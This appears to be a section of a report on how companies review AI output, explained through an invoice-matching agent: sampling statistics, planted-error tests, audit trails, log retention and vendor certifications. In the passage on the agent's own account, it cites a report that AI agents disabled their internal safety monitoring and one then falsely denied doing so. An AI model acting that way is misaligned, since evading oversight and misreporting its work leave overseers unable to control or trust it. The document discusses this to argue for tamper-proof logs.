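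Published failures also over-represent errors that outsiders can find. Anyone can check whether a cited book exists, but people outside the company are unlikely to notice that a $4,800 trucking bill was wrongly charged to the building project. The fact that most published failures involve citations is therefore weak evidence that reviewers miss citation errors more than other kinds.

### What executives report

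Surveys might fill this gap by asking about failures that never became public. In May 2026 Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports that 84% of the executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, yet 26% said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members.

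Press accounts differ on whether the errors reached those audiences before the audits detected them. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that the audits caught the errors first, which would make the result a success for review. But the errors had already reached those audiences, according to both Workiva's announcement and the survey report quoted by Associations Now (2026). Workiva's account of its own survey is more reliable.

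FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* reports that 76% of practitioners were at least somewhat confident in AI output in annual reports, compared with 84% of executives. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* adds that 45% of executives were very confident and 39% somewhat confident. Practitioners, who are closest to the work, were therefore slightly less confident than executives.

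An executive can know of one error and still be somewhat confident in the rest, so the two headline figures conflict less than they seem to, even though at least 10% of the executives must have given both answers (84% and 26% add up to 110%). The 26% figure also combines wrong numbers in board papers, which a director might quickly query, with wrong numbers in published reports. It represents about 220 executives, some of whom may work for the same company, and doesn't measure how many errors there were or how much AI output the companies produced. Workiva also benefits if finance departments worry about untraceable numbers. The survey is decent evidence that errors get past review at many companies, but it can't show how often.

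Many companies do not review all AI-generated content before using it. Accounting Today's article on the Deloitte report cites a McKinsey survey in which 27% of respondents at organizations using generative AI said that employees review all of it, and a similar share said that employees check 20% or less. In Accounting Today's *Humans*, David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, says that he has not seen many significant AI errors but sees a lot of people who forget to double-check.

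The share of errors a company catches depends on how much AI-assisted work staff review and how many of the errors in that work they catch. If staff review 60% of the work and catch half the errors in what they review, the company catches only 30% of all errors, assuming the unreviewed work has errors at the same rate. To double that share, staff would have to either catch every error in the work they review, which nobody achieves, or both review more work and catch a larger share of its errors.

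### What has made reviewers better

Of the ways researchers have tested to improve review, the most promising is showing people their own mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw the results of their first three programming tasks before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better, and they recognized the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Their confidence hardly changed. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may account for part of the gain.

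Reviewers may also catch more errors just after seeing the AI fail, though the effect may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a warning at the start of the month will do little for a clerk who then sees 50 correct matches in a row.

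Better tools can help reviewers a great deal when the evidence is hard to find. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), eight people had an hour to find errors planted in a research paper that an AI system had written. Four of them had only the paper and its code, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four could also question an AI "audit agent" with access to a full record of the work, and they found an average of 3.5 each. This second group reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error, while the first group reported 21, of which one matched.

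The exact ratio means little, because each group had four people and the researchers who tested the tool had also built it. But the way people used the tool is informative. When one participant doubted a warning from the audit agent and pointed to a figure in the paper, the agent withdrew the warning. The participant still made the judgment while the agent did the searching. The clerk could use similar help with an 80-page contract, but probably not with a one-page invoice.

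Another approach is to have people review the AI's work as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a spreadsheet agent that pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user can ask why, correct that step and let the agent continue. Sixteen people tried it alongside an ordinary agent and, according to the paper, caught errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. This approach suits a tax return or an annual budget, where a wrong assumption in an early step can be hidden in a total. It doesn't make sense for 2,000 invoices, because a clerk who approved each step would be doing most of the agent's work.

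Automatic citation checks address the failures in the courts more directly. Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5, now an old model, did best, catching 84% of the errors when it could search for evidence. Its overall score implies that more than half of its warnings were false. A lawyer can tolerate that many false warnings, because looking up a flagged case takes a few minutes and filing an invented one can bring a fine. But all the models did poorly on subtler errors, so the lawyer would still have to read the decisions that matter to the argument.

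Several popular remedies did little:

- **Bonuses:** Beck and colleagues offered half their workers the chance of a bonus for being in the most accurate 10%, which did not improve accuracy. The bonus was only 75 pence, so a larger one might have worked.
- **Explanations:** Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from adding plain-language explanations to the AI's assertions.
- **A better display:** In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, without making them meaningfully more accurate.
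- **Short training:** Brief courses for journal reviewers produced only modest improvements in the third peer-review trial.

Explanations and displays may help reviewers less than expected because they come from the same system that made the error. If the agent has read the wrong address, even a clear explanation of its match will repeat that address. The programmers who did well produced their own evidence. One noticed that the supplied example never tested a requirement about capital letters, tried it, and saw the code fail. Better displays can still be worthwhile if they save time, but a company should not reduce other checks just because its reviewers feel more confident.

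The choice of reviewer seems to matter more than any of these four remedies. The percentage of silent defects fixed was more than three times as high among advanced programmers as among beginners. A company that assigns the checking to its most junior staff, because the agent now does their former work, may be choosing the people least able to find the errors. It should also ask potential reviewers how they feel about AI, since an enthusiast who is well suited to introducing the agent may be the wrong person to check its work.

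The effort of making a correction also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In the emissions experiment, half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the other half only had to mark it wrong. Those who had to supply a figure let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66%. For invoices, requiring the correct figure may be a bad choice, because paying a supplier twice usually costs more than asking a buyer an unnecessary question.

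Many accounting systems have this problem built in. The clerk can approve a match with one click, but to correct it, the clerk must find the right order, select it and type a reason. The company could make approving a match as much work as correcting it by having the clerk enter the delivery address from the original invoice before the screen shows the agent's proposal. At ten seconds each, this would add a little over an hour a month for 400 invoices. The clerk would also have to open every invoice, including the 120 left until September 30.

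## How much testing justifies less review

Checking all 2,000 invoices takes 100 hours a month, and any of the agent's errors that the clerk misses stay in the books. The company may reasonably want to check fewer. To decide how many, it needs to know how often the agent is wrong and what share of its errors the clerk finds. It can only estimate these numbers, and a good result from a small test is easy to overrate.

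### How many clean checks support a claim

Suppose the clerk checks 20 invoices chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of the agent's matches were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would still be about 36% (0.95^20). An agent that makes 100 errors a month could therefore pass this test.

With 59 invoices, the chance falls just below 5%. If all 59 are right, either the error rate is below 5% or the company has had the kind of luck that comes less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. In general, if *n* randomly chosen items contain no errors, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p* when

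(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

| Claim about the error rate | Checks needed if none finds an error | Checks needed if one finds an error | Time for the clean sample, at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 3 hours |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 15 hours |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 150 hours |

Dividing three by the error rate gives nearly the same answers for clean samples. The last row requires more invoices than the company receives in a month. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and also gets 299 clean trials for a 1% rate. Kaur stresses that the trials must be roughly independent and resemble real use. The first 299 invoices of the month would not be representative if some suppliers bill only at the end of the month.

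The company has to choose its plan before it looks at any invoices. Suppose it plans to check 59, finds one error, and then checks another 34 to reach the 93 in the table. This gives the agent a second chance to pass, so an agent with a 5% error rate would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) tells government auditors not to enlarge a failed sample and then read the same table again.

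### Why customary audit samples are too small

Audit samples are usually smaller than 299 items. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large accounting firms and found that their usual assumptions lead to samples of 22 to 59 items for testing a control. The firms normally planned for no deviations. GAO's manual allows samples of 45 items with no deviations, 78 with one, or 105 with two.

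These numbers suit auditors, who ask whether staff generally carry out a control. The firms tolerate deviation rates of 5% to 10%, and GAO's table uses 5% with 90% confidence, because the auditors also have other evidence about the accounts. A missing signature also does not necessarily mean that the invoice is wrong. A company that wants to stop checking matches, however, needs to know how many of the matches are wrong, and a 5% error rate would mean 100 wrong matches a month.

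An auditor's sample of 25 would establish little, though a manager might still borrow it because it sounds official. According to McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which comes from the American accountants' guide to audit sampling, the true error rate could still be as high as 11.3% after 25 clean items, or 226 wrong matches a month.

### A sample of 299 invoices

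Suppose the company wants to claim an error rate below 1%, so the clerk checks 299 random invoices, which takes 15 hours. If the true rate is 2%, the sample should contain about six errors. The chance that it contains none is less than one in 400, so the sample will almost certainly fail to support the 1% claim. According to the McGraw Hill table, six errors in 300 items support only the claim that the rate is below 4.0%.

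(The formula assumes a very large number of invoices. With only 2,000, about 280 clean checks would be enough for the 1% claim. GAO's manual treats this correction as minor unless the sample exceeds a tenth of the total.)

A good agent can also fail the test. If its true error rate were 0.5%, a sample of 299 would be free of errors only about 22% of the time, so the company would usually have to reject a true claim. The company can avoid this by setting a limit well above the error rate it expects, or by combining samples from several months in which nothing changed. Requiring a sample with no errors mostly favors small samples, because they are the most likely to have none.

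### Planting errors to measure the reviewer

The number of errors the clerk finds depends on how many the agent makes and what share of them the clerk catches. The company can measure that share by planting errors. Suppose the manager changes 50 correct matches to wrong ones before the clerk sees them, keeps a list of them, and keeps any the clerk approves out of the books. If the clerk finds 35 of the 50, the catch rate is 70%.

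With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 56% to 81%. If the clerk reviews all 2,000 invoices and 40 are wrong, the best estimate is that 12 errors get through, but the number could plausibly be from 8 to 18. The company should use this range when it compares full review with the alternatives, because full review still misses some errors.

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, proposes a stricter rule, under which a company credits a reviewer only with the lower end of what a live test supports. The clerk would be credited with a little under 60%. To earn credit for 90%, a reviewer would have to catch 29 planted errors out of 29, and for 95%, 59 out of 59. These figures come from the same sampling formula, with missed errors in place of wrong matches. A reviewer who has had only a short test gets little credit under this rule,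 but the company can fix that by planting more errors.

A sample may also look clean because the clerk missed an error. If the clerk finds only 70% of errors, the 1% claim would require 427 apparently clean invoices instead of 299. Having a second person independently repeat the checks would reduce this problem but take more hours.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Suppose 25 of the 50 are wrong delivery addresses and 25 are duplicate invoices, and the clerk catches 23 of the addresses and 12 of the duplicates. The total is still 35, or 70%. But if three-quarters of the agent's real errors are duplicates and the rest are wrong addresses, the clerk will catch only about 59% of the agent's errors. The manager should therefore plant errors in the proportions that past corrections suggest, and add some of the kinds that reviewers tend to miss.

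AI reviewers may be especially likely to miss omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together they caught 93. In all seven cases they missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. An invoice that never reached the queue is an error of this type, and a test that only alters matches would not cover it. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

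The clerk will notice 50 extra errors in a single week and look harder. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), another test on scientific papers, spread 12 errors across three copies of each paper to keep them realistically rare. It varied the errors from subtle to blatant and kept one copy clean to count false alarms. The manager could similarly plant about four errors a week for three months and count how many correct matches the clerk rejects.

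### When checking stops being worth the time

A low error rate is not in itself a reason to stop checking, because the decision also depends on what an error costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a break-even point, the error rate below which checking costs more time than it saves:

break-even rate = time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it now)

If an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair now and 600 to sort out later, the break-even rate is about 0.85%. Under the sampling formula, a company would need 352 consecutive error-free audited drafts before it could claim that its system had reached that rate.

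For the invoices, suppose checking a match takes three minutes, correcting a wrong one takes five, and untangling it later takes three hours. The break-even error rate is then 3 ÷ 175, or about 1.7%. The validation test found error rates of 0.5% for suppliers with one open order and, after the developers added the delivery address, 3% for suppliers with several. On these figures, the clerk should keep checking the second group but doesn't need to check every match in the first. If a typical error took ten hours to untangle, the break-even rate would drop to about 0.5%, the same as the first group's error rate, and the case for checking that group less would be much weaker.

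Lijo's model gives a rough guide because it assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that each extra minute of checking has the same chance of finding it if it is still there. It also assumes that reviewers know the error rate. In a small experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the error rate was a tenth of its true value. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. People may react less sharply, but a manager who passes on a vendor's optimistic error rate could make the clerk's review worse.

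### Updates make old samples out of date

If the vendor replaces the model in June, the 299 clean checks from May are evidence about a system the company no longer uses. A new prompt or a different data feed can also make earlier checks outdated, even when the change looks like an improvement.

A new version of a model should be tested again before it goes live. In one of COSO's examples, a model that monitors expenses is retrained if its accuracy falls below a set level. As Emett describes it, people then test the new version side by side with the old one, and both the control owner and the reviewers must sign off before it returns to use.

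This comparison can take much less work than a new sample. The company runs the new version on last month's 2,000 invoices and compares its answers with the ones on record. If the two versions disagree on 30 invoices, the clerk reviews only those 30, which takes an hour and a half. If the new version is right on 20 of them, the old version is right on eight, and both are wrong on two, the new version makes 12 fewer errors a month. Two separate samples of 299 could hardly detect a difference that small. The comparison does not reveal errors that both versions share, so it shows whether the update made the agent worse but not how accurate the agent is.

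Vendors do not always announce their changes. Emett suggests watching for shifts in the agent's confidence scores, which may be an early sign of a change. Srivastava would also stop counting any test of a control after 180 days and let a newer failure cancel an earlier pass. The 180-day limit is a policy choice not based on data, but some limit is sensible when the company might not hear about an update.

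### Rare and expensive errors

Random samples measure common errors well but often miss rare ones. If one of the month's 2,000 invoices is a fraudulent bill for $400,000, a sample of 299 has only a 15% chance of including it.

Auditors deal with this by testing the largest items individually. All six firms in Christensen and colleagues' survey required or encouraged their staff to test every item larger than the misstatement they could tolerate. A company can do the same by having someone review every invoice above, say, $50,000, regardless of the agent's record. Checking 20 such invoices a month would take an hour.

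For the rest, the company can sample by value. In monetary unit sampling, which GAO's manual describes, every dollar has the same chance of selection, so larger invoices are more likely to be picked. With $6 million of invoices a month and 100 selections, the auditor would pick one dollar in every $60,000 and check the invoice it belongs to. An invoice of $60,000 or more is certain to be checked, while the $4,800 trucking invoice has an 8% chance. The method works badly for missing or understated invoices, because an invoice the agent recorded at a tenth of its true value has only a tenth of the chance of selection it should have.

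Some errors are too rare to measure with any practical sample. To show that the agent follows a fraudulent instruction less than once in 100,000 invoices, the company would need about 300,000 clean checks, or 15,000 hours of work. Kaur finds that for the rarest harms, no ordinary test of feasible size gives useful reassurance, and that deliberate attempts to provoke a failure can be far more informative. It is usually better to limit the damage such errors can do, as the company already does by not letting the agent release payments.

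### Errors that come in clusters

Some items are much harder for a system than its overall error rate suggests, as the scanned faxes were in COSO's case. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI models on six kinds of document work common in regulated finance. The models made no errors when extracting fixed fields from fund documents, but were right only about 80% of the time when reconciling a balance with a list of transactions. One model scored 93% across all the tasks but 32% on reconciliation. Most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones, so the models would probably do worse in a company.

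A random sample that is large enough for all invoices together may be too small for an important group of them. About a fifth of the invoices come from suppliers with several open orders, so a random sample of 299 contains about 60 of them. Even if all 60 were right, the company could claim only that the error rate in this group was below 5%. To claim a rate below 1%, it would need to check about 299 invoices from this group alone. The group has 400 invoices a month, so the company might as well check them all.

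Errors can also cluster in time. If a large supplier introduces a new invoice template on June 10, the system may misread every bill from that supplier from then on, and the May sample could not have revealed the problem. Emett recommends that two people review each new template before the company relies on the system to read it. Sampling a few bills each day, instead of drawing the whole sample at the end of the month, also reveals such a problem sooner.

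### When the reference answer is wrong

Each of these calculations assumes that the person who checks an item knows the right answer. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, distinguishes the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from nonsampling risk, which covers other ways an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion, such as overlooking an error in a document. Checking more invoices reduces the first risk but not the second.

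Ahuja found a mistake of this kind in the study's own answer key, which put a client in the wrong regulatory category. Two models had lost marks for giving the correct answer, and a third had looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the problem only because one result looked implausible. The analyst who validated the invoice agent asked the buyers about doubtful cases for the same reason.

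People may also disagree about what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, found that the share of notes with a flagged problem rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard of review changed. A company that wants to claim an error rate below 1% should write down beforehand what counts as an error, for example whether a correct match with a misspelled supplier name does. Otherwise, a manager who wants less checking can reach the target by changing the definition of an error.

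### What testing the system can replace

Testing, including independent validation, gives an error rate for a class of work but does not show that any particular item is right. At an error rate of 0.5%, the agent would mismatch about eight of this month's 1,600 invoices from suppliers with one open order, and the test results would not show which ones.

Testing can therefore replace routine review when the company is willing to accept a known number of errors. Eight wrong matches that accountants can later reverse may well be acceptable. The same reasoning applies to the contract summaries in the American Bar Association's example. If a lawyer checks 59 random summaries and finds no errors, fewer than 5% of the rest are probably wrong. That may be enough for a first look at a company's contracts, but not for a warranty that none of them contains a certain clause.

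When every item has to be right, someone has to review each one, however low the error rate is. A lawyer who files a motion with one invented case is not excused because the 199 cases cited in earlier motions were real. A $400,000 payment or a decision the company cannot reverse also needs its own review.

### From full review to sampling to exceptions

A company can reduce its checking in steps, using the evidence from each step to justify the next. For the invoices, the steps might look like this. The numbers are illustrative and exclude the time for keeping records.

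| Step | What the clerk checks | Hours a month | What the company needs before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | All 2,000 invoices | 100 | A count of errors for each group of suppliers, and a measured catch rate |
| Sampling | The 400 from suppliers with several open orders, the 20 others above $50,000, and 299 random invoices from the rest | 36 | Three months of samples that together support an error rate below 2% in the rest, with no change to the agent |
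| Exceptions | The same 400 and 20, anything else the agent or a fixed rule marks as doubtful, and 100 random invoices from the rest | 26, plus the doubtful cases | No further reduction without a new validation |

The first reduction saves the most time, and the second saves only about ten hours, so a cautious company could stop at sampling and lose little. At 20,000 invoices a month the difference would be greater, because the groups that the clerk checks in full grow with the volume, while the random sample need not.

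Full review is worth keeping until the company has counted enough corrections to know which invoices are safe to skip. It also makes sense to try the lighter review on a few hundred invoices first, while a second person checks the ones the clerk skips.

The random sample has to continue after the move to reviewing exceptions, because it is the only check on items that nobody thought doubtful. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the checking of payments in the main US food-aid program. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target if staff reviewed only the flagged cases, compared with 25 if they also kept some ordinary review. Even if the AI had flagged every error it could detect, it would have missed the types it could not. These results come from a simulation, but any exception queue would leave unflagged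 errors unreviewed in the same way.

Using the system's own confidence to select exceptions for review can work if the company tests it first. In Ahuja's study, tools that cited their sources and stated their confidence let reviewers check only 49% of the output, and errors in the unchecked output stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 setups. Ahuja chose the confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A company should do the same, because a threshold always looks good on the cases used to choose it. On summaries of long documents, the stated confidence was almost useless.

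The companies that build the most advanced AI have already moved very far toward less human review. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. These figures don't measure how many problems the monitors failed to flag.

The company should also decide in advance what will send it back a step:

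- **A change to the agent:** the clerk returns to the larger sample until the new version has passed its side-by-side test.
- **Too many errors in a sample:** three or more in the random 100 stop automatic posting, as in the written control, and the clerk reviews everything until someone finds the cause.
- **One serious error:** a duplicate or fraudulent payment has the same effect, even if the error rate looks fine.
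- **A weaker reviewer:** if a new clerk takes over or the catch rate falls, the company repeats the test with planted errors before it relies on that person's samples.
- **Growth:** a large rise in the number of invoices requires a new calculation.

The second trigger can easily miss a rise in errors. If the error rate among the unreviewed invoices rose from 0.5% to 2%, a monthly sample of 100 would contain three or more errors in only about one month in three. The manager should therefore also add up the errors found over several months.

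Growth in volume is easy to overlook because the agent itself doesn't change. Srivastava gives an invented example in which an AI system handles 300 refunds a day, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs $200. The expected loss is $219,000 a year, which is within the company's limit of $300,000 even with no checking, so a pilot at this volume would look like a success. At 1,644 refunds a day, the expected loss would be $1.2 million a year, and the company would have to stop about 75% of the wrong refunds to stay within its limit. Its reviewers can check 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the errors they see, so they would stop only 31%.

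Restoring an earlier level of review costs money and embarrasses whoever promised the savings, so a manager will be tempted to explain away a bad sample. Writing down which results will restore review, before the first reduction, makes that harder, though it still matters who has the authority to apply those rules.

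## Who should hold the evidence and who should decide

Suppose the accounts payable manager wants to move from sampling to reviewing exceptions. Over three months, the clerk has checked 897 random invoices and found 12 errors, but the company's plan allows at most 10. The manager rechecks the 12, decides that 3 were harmless differences in the spelling of a supplier's name, changes the spreadsheet to show 9 errors, and approves the reduction.

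The manager may be right about the three. But the same person ran the samples, kept the results, judged what they meant, made the decision and stood to gain from the savings. By the autumn, nobody else could find out that the samples had failed.

### Four jobs

Handling the evidence involves four jobs. Someone has to produce it by logging what the agent did, checking matches and recording corrections. Someone has to keep it where nobody can alter it. Someone has to challenge it, for example by asking whether the three spelling differences should count. Finally, someone has to decide whether the company can accept less review.

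People close to the work have to produce most of the evidence, because a clerk knows things a distant specialist does not, such as why a match was wrong. Different people can keep the evidence, challenge it and approve any reduction in review, for the same reason that companies separate paying a supplier from approving the payment. A manager who both produces and keeps the results can change them. A person who both challenges the evidence and approves the reduction has a reason to defend that approval when errors turn up later.

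A company that can separate only one job should separate the keeping of evidence. Storing the clerk's results where the manager can read but not edit them costs little, and the three errors would stay on the record. Others can discover and reverse a bad decision if its evidence is intact, but they can't easily check any decision once the evidence is gone.

### What each record can show

The records differ in what they prove. For the $4,800 trucking invoice, they would work like this.

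| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and standing instructions | Whether anyone told the agent how to handle two equal orders | Whether the agent followed the instructions |
| Inputs | Whether the agent received the delivery address | Whether the agent used it |
| Output and confidence score | That the agent proposed the building project, and how confidently | Why it did so |
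| Sources | Which documents the agent cited | Whether they support the match, until someone reads them |
| Model and configuration version | Which model, settings and threshold applied that day | How accurate that version was |
| Reviewer's corrections | That the clerk changed the match, and why | The errors the clerk missed |
| Test results | How often the agent was wrong on the tested invoices | Whether this match is right |
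| Exceptions | That a check stopped the invoice, and how someone resolved it | Errors that no check stopped |
| Approvals | Who accepted the match, and when | Whether that person looked at the invoice |

Some of these records are of little use alone. For example, a 2% error rate in a test is evidence about today's work only if the version number shows that the company still uses the agent it tested.

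For important uses of AI, Emett recommends an AI "bill of materials", a manufacturing term for the list of parts in a product. It would include the prompts, outputs, settings, standing instructions and any plugins, in enough detail to support an investigation or audit.

Suppose the project manager complains in May about how the trucking invoice was matched in March. If the saved input has no delivery address, the data feed is at fault. If the address is there, the instructions or the model are more likely the cause, and the company can use the version number to find other matches made with the same version. If the agent chose the warehouse but the entry went to the project, someone changed it later, and the approval log should show who. Without these records, the company would see only a wrong match with the clerk's name on it and would probably blame the clerk.

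Emett also suggests attaching the reason for each override to the transaction and recording disagreements between reviewers. If the clerk thinks an invoice belongs to the warehouse and the buyer thinks it belongs to the project, the record should show both opinions so that a later reader can tell a hard case from an obvious one.

The company first needs an inventory of its AI uses, since nobody can ask for evidence about a tool they don't know about. Emett's sample entry for a tool that reads invoices takes only a few lines to list the owner, the objective, the data sources, the model, where it runs, and how critical it is. The accounting firm PwC advises companies not to rely only on what staff report, because AI features can also arrive through software updates. PwC's *Responsible AI* adds that auditors may ask for both a policy and proof that people followed it. If the policy requires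 a risk assessment before launch, they may want to see the reviewer's comments and any escalated issues.

### Reconstructing a decision

A good record lets someone who was not involved judge the work later. Rochia (2026), in *Don't Trust. Verify*, distinguishes reviewing an output, which means judging whether it looks acceptable, from verifying it, which means examining the inputs, assumptions and alternatives behind it. Rochia, a former compliance officer in France's public finance administration, gives the example of a company that approves an AI-written summary of a regulation and acts on it. When someone questions the decision weeks later, the company can show that an employee approved the summary, but not how the AI reached its interpretation or whether another reading was possible.

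Verification in Rochia's sense also means knowing what the system could not have produced, because vendors set limits that they rarely document in a usable way. For example, if a vendor has tuned its assistant to avoid firm legal opinions, the assistant may describe a rule as "open to interpretation" more because of that tuning than because the rule is unclear.

This standard is too demanding for most work, and Rochia accepts that most companies cannot make a model's reasoning traceable. They can still reconstruct what surrounds the model. The reviewer of the regulatory summary could note which passages support it, what other reading seemed plausible and why that reading was less convincing. This might take 20 minutes, which is worthwhile if the summary will determine how the company treats thousands of customers.

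An invoice match doesn't need a record of the agent's reasoning, because anyone can compare the two delivery addresses again without knowing how the agent chose the purchase order. Such records matter most when no document can settle the question afterwards.

### How long to keep the logs

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the EU's AI Act requires a company that uses a high-risk AI system to keep the logs that the system generates automatically. The company must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions that already have documentation duties under EU financial law keep the logs with those documents.

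This duty has not started yet. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the duty's new starting dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I.

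The duty covers only logs under the company's control. If the vendor stores the logs and the contract gives the company no access, the company may have nothing to keep. It should settle access to the logs before signing.

An ordinary invoice agent is unlikely to count as high-risk under these rules, so the company would have to choose how long to keep the agent's logs. Six months would be too short, because an auditor who arrived in October would find nothing from before April. The company should keep the logs at least until the external auditors have finished with that year's accounts, and longer if tax or accounting law requires it.

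Keeping everything forever, however, creates a privacy problem. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework for bank examiners, a bank may treat prompts, outputs and logs as new data, which ra會 their own questions about access, retention and deletion. A hiring system's logs, for example, contain applicants' names and work histories, so putting a complete copy in a shared folder would seriously breach their privacy, even though the copy would be good evidence.

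### Why the agent's own account is not enough

At the end of the month, the invoice agent might report that it compared the delivery address on all 2,000 invoices. That report is also AI output and may be wrong for the same reasons as the matches. OpenAI has disclosed that agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks and that one then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A language model can fluently describe work it never did without any intent to deceive, just as it can cite a court case that doesn't exist.

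The software that runs the agent should therefore log which files the agent opened and which actions it took, and the agent should not have permission to change that log. If the log shows that the agent opened only 1,700 invoices, the company knows that the report is false. Likewise, the systems administrator should not be able to edit the log of their own threshold changes. The agent's own account of its work can still help an investigator decide where to look first.

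### The owner, the risk staff, the auditors and the vendor

Each of the four candidates for holding the evidence has something the others lack.

The accounts payable manager, who owns the work, knows the suppliers and sees problems first, but also gains if a reduction in review is approved. Emett suggests tying performance objectives to accuracy, safety and compliance as well as to adoption. If every duplicate payment reduced the manager's bonus, the manager would have less reason to approve a doubtful reduction. This helps only with errors that someone eventually finds. The manager should therefore produce the evidence and may propose less review, but should not hold the only copy of the evidence or make the final decision.

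Risk staff have less to gain. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 in April, gives misaligned incentives between developers and validators as an example of a conflict of interest. But under the guidance, the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on how the bank organizes its risk function. A risk analyst might accept the manager's explanation of the three spelling differences, while a buyer might know that "Hartley Transport" and "Hartley Transport North" are two companies with separate bank accounts, which would mean all three errors were real. An independent challenger who doesn't ask people like the buyer may miss such errors.

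A central risk team can also become a bottleneck. In *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, Recamara quotes Tom Puthiyamadam of the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton, who recommends setting policy and risk criteria centrally and delegating the assessments to trained reviewers in each division. For the invoices, the central team would decide what counts as an error and set the acceptable error rate, and an analyst elsewhere in finance would apply the rule. This is sensible for a company with hundreds of AI uses, but it returns some of the judgment to divisions that want the savings. The central team should therefore repeat a few of the assessments itself.

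Internal auditors are the most independent of the four, but they would lose that independence if they kept the logs or approved the reductions they later had to audit. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, internal audit should similarly evaluate whether model risk management is rigorous, and generally should not duplicate the validation. Auditors need the right to read all the evidence at any time and to keep copies of what they tested. They could compare those copies with the company's records a year later to see whether someone had changed the records.

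The vendor has information that nobody else has, including its own test data, the results of many customers and the date of each model update. A company should ask for this evidence but should not let the vendor hold the only copy, because the vendor also sells the product and the company may lose access when the contract ends. That is also when the two are most likely to argue about past errors. Exporting the logs to the company's own storage every month largely solves this.

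### What a vendor's certificate covers

Vendors asked for evidence often provide a SOC 2 report or an ISO 42001 certificate. Both are worth having, but neither gives the tool's error rate on the customer's invoices.

In a SOC 2 report, an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The report may list controls that the customer has to operate, such as removing former employees' access, and a customer who doesn't read the report will miss them. For controls over financial reporting, the customer's auditors usually want a SOC 1 report instead.

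ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. A certificate means an outside body found that the organization's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments met the standard, within a stated scope. That scope may leave out the product the customer is buying, and the certificate is not a rating of any model's accuracy.

Suppose the vendor updates its model on June 3 and the invoice agent begins to confuse delivery addresses. The SOC 2 report may be evidence that only authorized employees could make the change, and the ISO certificate may be evidence that the vendor assesses the risks of its updates. Both can be true even if the customer's error rate doubles.

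Only harmonized standards, which the EU has published for this purpose, can create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act, so an ISO 42001 certificate does not. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 there was one such standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management at organizations that provide AI.

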